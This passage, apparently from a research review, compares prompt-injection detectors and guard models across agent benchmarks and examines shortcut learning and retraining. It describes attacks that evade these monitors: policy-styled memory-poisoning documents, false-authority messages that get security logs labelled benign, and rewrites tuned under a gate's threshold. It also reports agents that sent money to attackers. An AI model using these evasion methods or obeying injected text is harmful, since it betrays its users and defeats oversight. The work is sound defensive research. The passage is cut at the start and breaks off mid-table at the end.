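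PIGuard and PromptArmor are more informative because they flagged only 0.3% and 1% of harmless texts, so their gaps can't come from a general tendency to raise alarms. Dash and colleagues' benchmark has 3,240 attack cases, but the percentages for these two defences fit a smaller sample of 300, with 180 attacks that had open signs and 120 that looked legitimate. Even at that size, PIGuard's 95% intervals are well apart, at 44% to 59% for attacks with open signs and 12% to 26% for those that looked legitimate. Looking legitimate therefore made attacks harder to catch but not undetectable, since the second interval is clearly above zero.

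## Do other classifiers and benchmarks show the same reversal?

Other studies find that a detector can do well on one set of attacks and badly on another, though few show a contrast as stark as that reported by Ahad and colleagues, in which ten attacks were flagged and seventy documents passed. More often, the ranking of detectors reverses from one set of attacks to another. The most detailed evidence comes from Liu, who ran fifteen injection detectors and two general-purpose language models on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA.

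### Labelling tool outputs without an agent

AgentDojo and τ-bench supply the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. A script can make those calls in order, such as changing a password and then paying a bill, and record what each tool returns. No language model takes part and nobody has planted an attack in the simulated environment, so every output is harmless. Besides the 339 outputs from AgentDojo, Liu got 1,533 from τ-bench's 675 retail and airline tasks.

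Liu got injected outputs by planting an attack at every point where AgentDojo lets an outsider write, such as the description of a calendar event, and running the same calls again. An output contains the attack if it differs from its clean counterpart and is harmless if it is identical, even if there is an attack elsewhere in the environment. Liu had first tried searching each output for the attack text, but AgentDojo wraps long text when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output carrying one of the attack templates as harmless.

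τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks. Liu added InjecAgent's instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write, and got 584 injected outputs. BIPIA supplied 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected texts, with only the attack strings that BIPIA reserves for testing.

Liu set the thresholds to give a 1% false-positive rate on the same harmless texts used in the test. An operator would have to set the threshold in advance, so the reported detection rates are somewhat higher than an operator should expect.

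### Rank reversals across three benchmarks

Here are eight of the fifteen detectors, in order of their BIPIA results. The last two columns give false alarms at the default threshold, from the runs with no attack in place:

| Detector | BIPIA, detection at 1% false positives | AgentDojo, same | τ-bench, same | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
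| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

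PIGuard's rank changes sharply, and so do the ranks of Prismor and Sheltron, which trade places between the two agent benchmarks. The AgentDojo figures come from three attack templates, but five others gave similar results (7.9% for PIGuard, 79.4% for Prismor and 26.4% for Sheltron).

Kendall's $\tau$, which has nothing to do with τ-bench, measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every pair of items:

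$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

From best to worst, the order on BIPIA is PIGuard, Sheltron, Prismor. The order is reversed on AgentDojo, so all three pairs flip and $\tau=-3/3=-1$. On τ-bench the order is Sheltron, PIGuard, Prismor, so only the pair of PIGuard and Sheltron flips relative to BIPIA, and $\tau=(2-1)/3\approx 0.33$.

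All fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. Counting them from Liu's detection rates gives:

| Benchmarks compared | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in the opposite order | Kendall's $\tau$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA and AgentDojo | 53 | 52 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| AgentDojo and τ-bench | 67 | 38 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| BIPIA and τ-bench | 69 | 36 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

Knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA lets us guess which did better on AgentDojo no better than chance. Leaving out PIGuard raises $\tau$ only to 0.12, so PIGuard alone doesn't explain this. The other two values are harder to interpret. With fifteen detectors, $\tau$ has to reach about 0.38 to be significant at the 5% level, so there may be a moderate relationship that the sample is too small to confirm.

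False alarms were much more consistent. The detectors ranked similarly by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks ($\tau=0.67$, $p=0.001$), so a detector that flags harmless tool outputs in a simulated office will probably do the same in a simulated shop. The flagged outputs are often trivial. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change.

These cases are rank reversals, but they don't establish classifier inversion because the thresholds differ between benchmarks. Prismor's low detection rate on τ-bench may have the same cause as PIGuard's on AgentDojo. Prismor flags 46.2% of the harmless τ-bench outputs at its default threshold, so it needs a much stricter threshold to reduce that to 1%. Liu gives default-threshold detection rates only for PIGuard, ProtectAI v2 and the two language models, so it's unclear whether Prismor or Sheltron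 would invert at a fixed threshold.

Two detectors can even swap ranks within one benchmark. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a fine-tuned DeBERTa model separated attacks from harmless texts better than a smaller DistilBERT model over most of the range of thresholds. Below a 10% false-positive rate, DistilBERT did better, with a partial AUROC of 0.937 against DeBERTa's 0.850. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* likewise found no detector that was best on every test set. A simple word-based baseline did comparatively well when the harmless texts resembled attacks, but lost this advantage on a larger standard benchmark.

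### What Liu found in the training data

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for copies of benchmark texts and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which are whole emails, tables and code answers with and without attacks. The data includes 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half but none of the test-half attacks, so PIGuard was not trained on the exact attack strings in Liu's test. But both halves come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of document, and including the training half in the test would have raised PIGuard's detection rate only from 95.1% to 97.9%. The high BIPIA score therefore reflects PIGuard's performance on material very similar to its training data.

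The same training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, where all the injected outputs have the same form, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Liu concludes that the form of the training texts matters, and that training on the attack strings doesn't help when the surrounding text is new.

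The comparison is too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the nine unseen attacks account for their proportional share of the outputs, about 85 outputs carry them, and the margin of error on the difference is roughly 11 percentage points. The actual margin is probably wider, because outputs that carry the same attack tend to get similar scores.

The other half of Liu's argument concerns Horizon-Labs, which leads both agent benchmarks. Its training set includes five public datasets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses, but Liu found no attack text from AgentDojo, BIPIA or InjecAgent in them. Horizon-Labs therefore seems to generalize to new attacks of a similar form.

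Liu could audit only these two detectors, however, and the search finds only exact copies. Horizon-Labs is also larger than PIGuard (308 million parameters against 184 million) and reads more text (up to 2,048 tokens against 512). The benchmarks differ too. Every AgentDojo attack tries to make the agent take an action, while many BIPIA attacks only ask for a harmless unrelated task. Apart from PIGuard, no detector caught more than 39% of these harmless requests, and most caught at most 20%. Some of the low BIPIA scores may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as an attack. Even so, Liu's account fits with other evidence that testing on familiar datasets overstates how well detectors work. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), for example, found lower scores on datasets left out of training.

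### Judges that know what the user asked for

The two language models in Liu's study, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had information that ordinary detectors lack. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and had to answer whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the Qwen judge caught 57.4% of the injections in AgentDojo and 54.3% of those in τ-bench, while the Llama judge caught 55.3% and 78.3%. Llama-3.1-8B can't have memorised AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark came out. However, its AgentDojo result is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 27% to 75%. A few harmless outputs with high scores make the strict threshold unstable.

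The judges caught only 14.9% and 8.3% of the attacks in BIPIA. The Qwen judge caught over 60% of the attacks that involved code, but 1% of those that changed how the model should answer the user's own question, such as by reversing the text. The prompt asked about actions and tasks, and Liu didn't try other wordings. Wording can matter a lot. When Fomin tried four versions of a judge prompt on the same indirect injections, detection ranged from 11% to 93%, and false alarms rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

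Sheltron is the only one of the fifteen detectors that can also take the user's request as input, though its documentation doesn't describe this use. Adding the request improved its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91, but detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron also flagged 69.7% of the harmless τ-bench outputs with the request, up from 4.4% without it.

### Which detectors hold up?

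Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender are the clearest counterexamples to rank reversal. They rank first and second on AgentDojo and first and third on τ-bench, with almost no false alarms on either. The two Prompt Guard 2 models are also fairly consistent across both benchmarks, at 58% to 69%.

This consistency doesn't extend to BIPIA, where Horizon-Labs still ranks third but detects only 37.7% of attacks, and Wolf Defender falls to twelfth with 3.5%. Wolf Defender's AgentDojo result should also be treated with some caution, because its developers report testing it on a benchmark built from AgentDojo's attacks and don't publish its training data. Horizon-Labs's results are better evidence that a detector can work across different agents. However, AgentDojo and τ-bench are both simulations, and Liu chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench. Putting them in reviews or in messages from sellers might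 have favoured other detectors.

### One threshold and two kinds of attack

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) is a direct test for inversion because it kept each detector's threshold fixed. Biswas set each threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection of direct attacks, then applied it to 396 jailbreak prompts and to 150 BIPIA documents with an instruction added at the end. These instructions are meant to change the answer's form, for example by telling the model to reply in emoji or another language.

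| Detector | Jailbreak prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Hijacked documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 91.7% | 19.6% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 99.0% | 16.6% | 30.7% | 14.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 86.4% | 1.3% | 30.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 91.9% | 8.8% | 19.5% | 0.1% |

The smaller Prompt Guard 2 comes close to a classifier inversion. It flagged 92% of jailbreaks but only 3% of hijacked documents, hardly more than its rate on harmless ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.955 on jailbreaks to 0.585 on hijacked documents, so it could barely tell hijacked documents from harmless ones at any threshold. The Qwen judge also missed many hijacked documents, but its AUROC on them was still 0.909, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

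High thresholds don't explain the missed documents. The three trained detectors had fixed thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, far below the usual 0.5, and raising them to 0.5 could only have reduced detection. However, these low thresholds weaken another of Biswas's findings, that the detectors are nearly certain when they miss an attack, because any attack they miss must score below 0.028, which is already close to zero.

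Biswas put each attack at the end of a document and cut every detector input at 512 tokens, so truncation could have removed the attack from a long document. Truncation can't explain most of the larger Prompt Guard's misses, because that model caught 78% of the scam and misinformation texts that Biswas added in the same position to documents from the same pool.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, report the same kind of contrast on a smaller scale. They built test projects for a coding agent, planted attacks in files such as READMEs, contributing guides and scripts, and combined each project's files into one text. The 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 19 combined texts but all three explicit jailbreak-style controls. ProtectAI v2 and LlamaFirewall's scanner, which uses Prompt Guard 2, gave the same result.

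This looks like classifier inversion, but the samples are very small. At 95% confidence, Prompt Guard 2's flag rate is at most 17% for the bundles and at least 44% for the controls. Singh and Srinivasa also kept only the first 512 tokens of each bundle, and they don't know whether those tokens always included the attack text. They decline to attribute the misses to the documentation style.

They also ran the LlamaFirewall scanner live on three banking tasks adapted from AgentDojo. It passed all 26 tool results, including eight that carried an attack, and the agent sent money to the attacker in all four runs where it read an attack. Those runs include repeats of the same tasks, and eight messages are too few to estimate the overall detection rate reliably, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Liu's 69.4% for Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo. The scanner's threshold of 0.9 and its altering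 of a text's spacing before scoring may also explain some of the difference.

### The same attack with and without a web page

The text around an attack can also change which detector looks best. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, built a system that searches automatically for attacks on web agents. They then tested nine guard models on 79 of its attack texts, first alone and then inside the page descriptions that an agent reads. Combining the attacks with 31 such descriptions gave 817 injected texts, and they had 109 clean descriptions for comparison. Six of the guards show the range of results:

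| Guard model | Attack inside a page flagged | Attack alone flagged | Clean page flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 89.5% | 55.7% | 98.2% |
| DataSentinel | 32.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 15.8% | 53.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.3% | 59.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.3% | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 3.4% | 1.3% | 2.8% |

DataSentinel beats the Llama Guards when the attack is inside a page but loses to them when the same attack text is presented alone, so their ranking reverses. No guard shows classifier inversion here, since none caught nearly all the attacks in either condition. ProtectAI v2's 89.5% flag rate doesn't show that it detects attacks, because it flagged clean pages even more often.

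Syros and colleagues point out that the developers of all nine guards report near-perfect results in their own tests. The attacks in *MUZZLE* were tuned only to influence the agents, not to evade the guards. But the 817 texts share 31 page descriptions, so they are far from independent. There were also no short harmless texts to compare with the standalone attacks, so Llama Guard 4 might flag many harmless instructions of that length as well.

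*BrowseSafe++* (2026) also found that the ranking of models changes with how the test represents a web page, and that different representations expose different attacks. It tested much stronger models than Liu's judges. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% to 5% of harmless pages, the lowest rate among the frontier models, with an F1 score of 84 to 87 out of 100 (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct). Across fifteen models, 74% of the injected instructions that a model followed were ones it had flagged as attacks in a separate detection test.

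*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten harm classifiers, including Llama Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks. This suggests the problem isn't confined to injection detectors, though the prompts were requests to a chatbot, not documents in an agent's memory.

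### Attacks with no open command

Nearly all the attacks above are explicit instructions. AgentDojo's templates address the model directly, BIPIA's hijacks are commands about how to answer, and the project files list steps for the coding agent to take. A policy-styled document only states a rule, so none of these results reproduces the failure to flag the seventy poisoned documents.

The closest match comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, whose first author is Yinuo Liu, not the Zhuowen Liu of the fifteen-detector study. They collected texts from existing attacks on web agents, and two annotators marked which ones contained explicit instructions. One attack, EIA, plants elements in a web page to make the agent enter the user's personal details there. Some of its texts contain a command and others don't:

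| Web text | Number of texts | Flagged by Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Flagged by DataSentinel | Flagged by PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, with explicit instructions | 62 | 62 | 61 | 57 |
| EIA, without explicit instructions | 186 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VPI (deceptive pop-ups), with explicit instructions | 114 | 0 | 98 | 109 |
| Pop-up attack, with explicit instructions | 216 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless web text | 1,502 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

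All three detectors show classifier inversion between the two kinds of EIA text. This evidence is stronger than that from the ten memory attacks in Ahad and colleagues' experiment because both groups are larger, the attack is the same in both, and there are harmless texts of the same general type for comparison. For Prompt Guard 2, the 95% bounds on the share of texts flagged are at least 94% for texts with a command and at most 2% for texts without one.

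For two of the detectors, the zeros follow from how they work. DataSentinel gives a language model a secret key to repeat, along with the text to check. It flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key, since this suggests that the model obeyed an instruction in the text instead. If the text contains no instruction, the model has nothing else to obey and can repeat the key as usual. PromptArmor asks GPT-4o whether the text contains a malicious instruction, and "no" is literally correct when there isn't one.

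An open command doesn't always get a text flagged, though. Prompt Guard 2 caught every EIA text with a command but none of the VPI web texts, which also contain commands, so it may be reacting to something particular to the 62 EIA texts. All three classifiers missed nearly every Pop-up text, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the extra text around the command. Unlike Ahad and colleagues, who checked whether their documents work on an agent, Liu and colleagues didn't check this for each text without a command.

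They also tested the command's effect more directly by rewriting malicious forum posts and issue reports to remove the explicit instructions while keeping the attacker's aim. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. (The main results give 61% for the original texts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Removing the command made the attacks harder to catch, but GPT-4o still recognised some of them without it.

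## What do guard models learn from attack corpora, and does retraining change it?

Detectors often miss an attack once its explicit command is removed, even though the attacker's aim hasn't changed. They may have learned to recognise the command rather than the aim. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a cue that separates the classes in its training data but isn't reliably connected to what its developers wanted it to recognise.

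### How training rewards a cue

Fine-tuning takes a model that already processes language well and adjusts it on texts labelled malicious or harmless. To see what this rewards, suppose each text reduces to a few yes-or-no cues $x_j$ with weights $w_j$. The classifier's score is

$$p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_j w_jx_j\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Let the label $y$ be 1 for malicious texts and 0 for harmless ones. With the usual loss function, each training step changes a weight in proportion to

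$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-p_i)\,x_{ij}$$

Malicious texts that contain the cue raise its weight and harmless texts that contain it lower the weight, regardless of why the cue is there. The error $y_i-p_i$ shrinks as the classifier improves, so once one cue separates the classes, little error remains to change the weights of other cues.

Take an invented corpus of 100 attacks and 100 harmless texts. Every attack contains an override phrase, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and no harmless text does. Sixty of the attacks and 20 of the harmless texts ask for private data. All weights start at zero, so every text scores 0.5. The first step is $100\times0.5/200=0.25$ for the phrase and $(60-20)\times0.5/200=0.10$ for the request. The request is informative, but the phrase soon makes it redundant. By the time the phrase's weight reaches 10, the request's weight has levelled off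 at about 0.9, and $b$ is about −5.35. The scores are then:

| Text | Override phrase | Asks for private data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack from the training corpus | Yes | Yes | 0.996 |
| Harmless text from the training corpus | No | No | 0.005 |
| Policy-styled document | No | Yes | 0.01 |
| Harmless sentence that quotes the phrase | Yes | No | 0.99 |

At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier makes no errors on its own corpus but detects none of the attacks in a second corpus, where every attack is a document styled as policy. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would catch those documents but would also flag every genuine policy that contains a request for private data. The last row shows a false alarm caused by vocabulary.

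A real guard model forms its own cues, and far more of them, but its final layer learns in much the same way. A cue can be a phrase, a layout or anything else that reveals which dataset a text came from. If all the harmless texts are office emails and all the attacks come from a hacking game, email formatting separates the classes perfectly.

### Leaving one dataset out

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out texts from the datasets they trained it on. Cues that identify a dataset work equally well on the training and test texts, so this test can't show whether the classifier relies on them. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, developers train the classifier on all the datasets except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

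In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts. Two of them share a source and count as one, which leaves 17 rounds. Six of the 17 contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so anything that identifies one of those datasets also reveals the label. The classifiers were logistic regressions, as in the toy example, but their cues were 4,096 numbers read from inside Llama-3.1-8B as it processed each text.

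AUROC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 with one dataset left out, which means the chance that a harmless text outscored a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. When the cues came from three other language models, AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 classifiers that each use their own scale. But AUROC within BIPIA alone was only 0.655, which differences in scale can't explain. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 percentage points across five datasets that mix attacks with harmless texts, so the single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop either. Results varied widely across datasets and base models. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks without training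 on any of them, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of the training data, which bears on whether more data would help. Accuracy on the three indirect-injection datasets averaged 62.3% when each was left out separately and 61.6% when all three were left out together. Training on two of the datasets therefore barely helped the classifier with the third, on average. For LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, accuracy was 9.9 points higher when the classifier wasn't trained on the other two.

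### How many of the cues are shortcuts?

To look at individual cues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features that people can often interpret. For each feature, Fomin compared its weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after training without dataset $i$, and took the worst case:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

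A feature's retention is the fraction of its weight that remains when one dataset is left out, so a feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.5 has a retention of 0.25. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 in Gemma-3-27B (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7. A separate classifier trained to identify which dataset a text came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

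This shows that shortcuts were available and that the classifiers gave them weight, but not that the shortcuts caused the drop in AUROC, and Fomin doesn't claim this. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, average AUROC barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information.

Removing the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identify the datasets lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a text's dataset evidently also identifies the text as an attack, so a developer can't remove all of it without losing some that helps detect attacks. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, and none improved overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

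### Released guards on the same datasets

Fomin also ran released guards on these texts. The table gives the share flagged in each category, with Fomin's own classifier, tested on left-out datasets, for comparison:

| Guard model | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
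| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's classifier | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 6.8% |

ProtectAI v2 meets the definition of classifier inversion when its results on extraction attacks are compared with those on harmful requests. This is less alarming than it looks, because a plain harmful request contains no injection to detect. The model's 8.0% score on indirect injections is a real weakness, though. Deepset's detector would look excellent in a test that included no harmless texts.

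The 100% figures may also be misleading. The extraction attacks all try to make a model reveal a secret password, and all use the same system prompt, which forbids the model to reveal it. No harmless text in the collection has that prompt, so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging the prompt rather than the attack that follows it.

### Trigger words in harmless text

Li and Liu's harmless trigger-word sentences test for the error in the last row of the toy example. To choose the trigger words, they ranked words by frequency in attack texts and in harmless texts, then looked for words whose ranks differed widely. A language model and three reviewers filtered the list, and GPT-4o mini then wrote sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words.

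The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99.1% of these sentences and 97.1% of real attacks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.3% of the sentences but only 28.3% of the attacks. Li and Liu tested ProtectAI v2 on a harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code and found that the model's attention was concentrated on the word "ignore".

They then developed a way to find and correct such biases in their own detector, PIGuard. After a first round of training, they gave it every entry in its vocabulary on its own. A single word can't be an attack, so any word that it flagged was a shortcut. They had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these words, added them to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch:

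| Training data | Attacks detected | Harmless trigger-word sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 70.2% | 24.8% |
| With 435 generated examples in underrepresented formats | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| With the 1,000 harmless texts as well | 77.4% | 12.7% |

As the second row shows, adding attacks in formats such as emails and tables improved detection but also strengthened the bias towards trigger words. Adding harmless texts that contained the same words removed most of that bias without reducing detection. When Li and Liu merely continued training the existing model on those texts, false alarms fell only to 31.9%.

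The improvement may be partly specific to the test, since GPT-4o mini wrote both the test sentences and the corrective ones in much the same way. PIGuard still raised false alarms on Liu's harmless AgentDojo outputs.

### What AprielGuard trained on

The same questions apply to AprielGuard. If its training really covered memory poisoning, its failure on the seventy policy-styled documents is the most informative result in *The Misattribution Gap*.

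The developers' paper, *AprielGuard*, gives few details on that point. All the training data is synthetic. The developers generated harmful content with Mixtral-8x7B and their own uncensored models, and built attacks from generated text, templates and rules. They also added typing errors, paraphrases and character substitutions to make the guard less sensitive to changes in spelling and wording. The published breakdown adds up to 327,714 texts, of which 93,048 (28%) are adversarial, meaning they are meant to manipulate a model. It sorts the texts by safety, manipulation and format, and gives no separate figure for memory poisoning.

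The breakdown does reveal one possible shortcut:

| Training texts | Total | Adversarial | Share adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| With unsafe content | 131,196 | 71,972 | 55% |
| With safe content | 196,518 | 21,076 | 11% |

In these data, unsafe texts are five times as likely to be adversarial as safe ones. A guard that learned this association would tend to pass a policy-styled document, which has no obviously unsafe content. The developers also used a judge model and keyword checks to discard texts that were meant to be unsafe but came out safe. This filtering is sensible, but it could also remove the subtlest examples.

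The developers' test of AprielGuard on simulated workflows includes attacks on an agent's memory, but the published scores don't separate them from attacks on prompts, tool parameters or messages between agents. The test has 3,157 attacks, so a guard could miss 284 attacks on memory and still match AprielGuard's overall detection rate of 91%. The developers built both the training data and the test, which makes the test more like ordinary cross-validation than leave-one-dataset-out testing. On public benchmarks, AprielGuard's detection rate for manipulation was about the same (92%), but it flagged 11% of harmless texts, compared with 1% on the developers' test.

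AprielGuard's result of zero out of seventy doesn't show whether training on policy-styled documents would fail, because the model's training data may have included few or no texts like them.

### The same aim in different words

If guards rely on wording, rewording an attack while keeping its aim should change whether they flag it. The plain-directive test did this with only five documents. Two larger studies varied the wording of attacks more systematically, but they mainly measured whether a language model obeyed the attack, not whether a trained guard flagged it.

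Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, used GPT-4o mini, by now an old model, as a security analyst that labels log entries. An intruder controls parts of these entries, such as the web address in a request, and can plant a message there for the analyst. They took 120 logs of attacks for each condition and added messages that all had the same aim, to get the log labelled benign. The table gives the share that succeeded:

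| Wording of the message | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Keyword filter added | Fixed set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open order to ignore instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claim to come from someone in authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Imitation of the system's own output | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Order made to look encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The open order, which injection detectors are best at catching, never got a log labelled benign, so a detector that caught only that wording would have prevented none of the mislabelling. It did succeed on other tasks, in up to 15% of cases when the model summarised logs and up to 9% when it recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and it predicted that the open order would succeed 92% of the time without a defence. A training corpus assembled from the older literature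 could be out of date in the same way. Each run included 80 harmless logs, but the results cover only the malicious ones, so we can't tell whether the defences increased false alarms.

The second study points the other way. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, hid instructions in forum-style web pages and had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions from them. The instructions told the model to do things like promote a product or switch language. A larger model then rewrote them in several styles. Kev-4B, a small model that scores fixed answers to questions about a text, acted as a gate that could drop a page before the answering model read it:

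| Wording of the instruction | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.9% | 16.8% |
| Paraphrased | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| With false authority | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Written to suit the answering model's prompt | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| With altered characters | 16.6% | 9.3% |

False authority made these attacks much weaker, but so did plain paraphrasing, so the rewriting itself may have weakened them. The tasks also differ. In the log study, the claim of authority concerned the question the model had to decide, whereas an order to promote a product has nothing to do with a forum question. Authority can evidently help an attack or have no effect, depending on the model's task.

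An attack can fail without the gate dropping it, so the table doesn't show the gate's detection rate for each wording. The false-positive rate was 2.2% (4 of 186 harmless pages with instructions for human readers).

Ghadamyari and Habibi came closer to testing the gate itself by letting the rewriting model see the gate's scores. Within eight attempts per page, the model brought all 200 pages below 0.35, under the gate's threshold of 0.5. But only 3.5% of the rewritten instructions worked with the gate in place, compared with 6.5% of the originals. They conclude that the AI is less likely to follow instructions that no longer address it.

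That trade-off doesn't help defenders against the policy-styled documents in *The Misattribution Gap*, which contained no explicit commands but which agents still followed as company rules.

### Retraining on memory poisoning

If the missing style is the problem, adding it to the training data should help. Dash and colleagues tried this with PIGuard and CommandSans, and also adapted PromptArmor to memory poisoning:

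| Defence | Attacks with open signs | Attacks that look legitimate | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, original | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, original | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, original | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

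Retraining almost closed the gap between PIGuard's detection rates for attacks with and without open signs. A lower threshold can't explain this, because it would have raised detection of both kinds, but detection of attacks with open signs fell slightly. Retraining must have changed which cues the detector uses.

Retraining also increased false alarms sixteenfold, so whether it is an improvement depends on who has to read the alerts. Suppose a store receives 10,000 harmless texts and ten attacks that look legitimate. The original PIGuard would catch about two of the attacks and raise 33 false alarms. The retrained version would catch about five and raise 533.

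Retraining helped CommandSans more clearly. The original version flagged legitimate-looking attacks less often than harmless texts, while the retrained version flagged them five times as often as harmless texts. PromptArmor got worse or stayed the same on every measure.

Dash and colleagues conclude that detection didn't meaningfully improve and that the weakness is structural rather than a matter of training data. PromptArmor's result supports this conclusion, as does the fact that every retrained or adapted version still missed more than half of the attacks that looked legitimate. But the two retrained classifiers improved enough on those attacks to show that training data matters. The experiment also can't establish an upper limit on detection, since another training set or a larger classifier might do better.

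The retraining result also doesn't show whether the gains extend to unseen styles of attack. Dash and colleagues generated each class of attack in their benchmark from its own template, and they don't describe how they divided the texts between retraining and testing. If both sets contained texts from the same templates, the test was easier for the retrained detectors than a new kind of poisoned document would be. To measure performance on unseen styles, the researchers would need to leave a whole class of attack out of retraining and then test the detectors on it.

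### A guard trained on tool responses

Dingeto and Leeney (2026) ran tests of that kind in *AgentRedBench*. Their guard, AgentRedGuard, is a 142-million-parameter classifier that checks the text business services such as Gmail and Salesforce return to an agent. Language models wrote new attacks for each run. The attacks exploit gaps in the user's request instead of openly overriding it. For example, when the user hasn't said who should get an email, an attack may supply the wrong recipient.

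The corpus contained 660 attack texts and 3,070 harmless ones. Dingeto and Leeney left four services out of training and used them to compare AgentRedGuard with existing guards:

| Guard model | Attacks flagged | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRedGuard | 132 of 133 | 0 of 110 |
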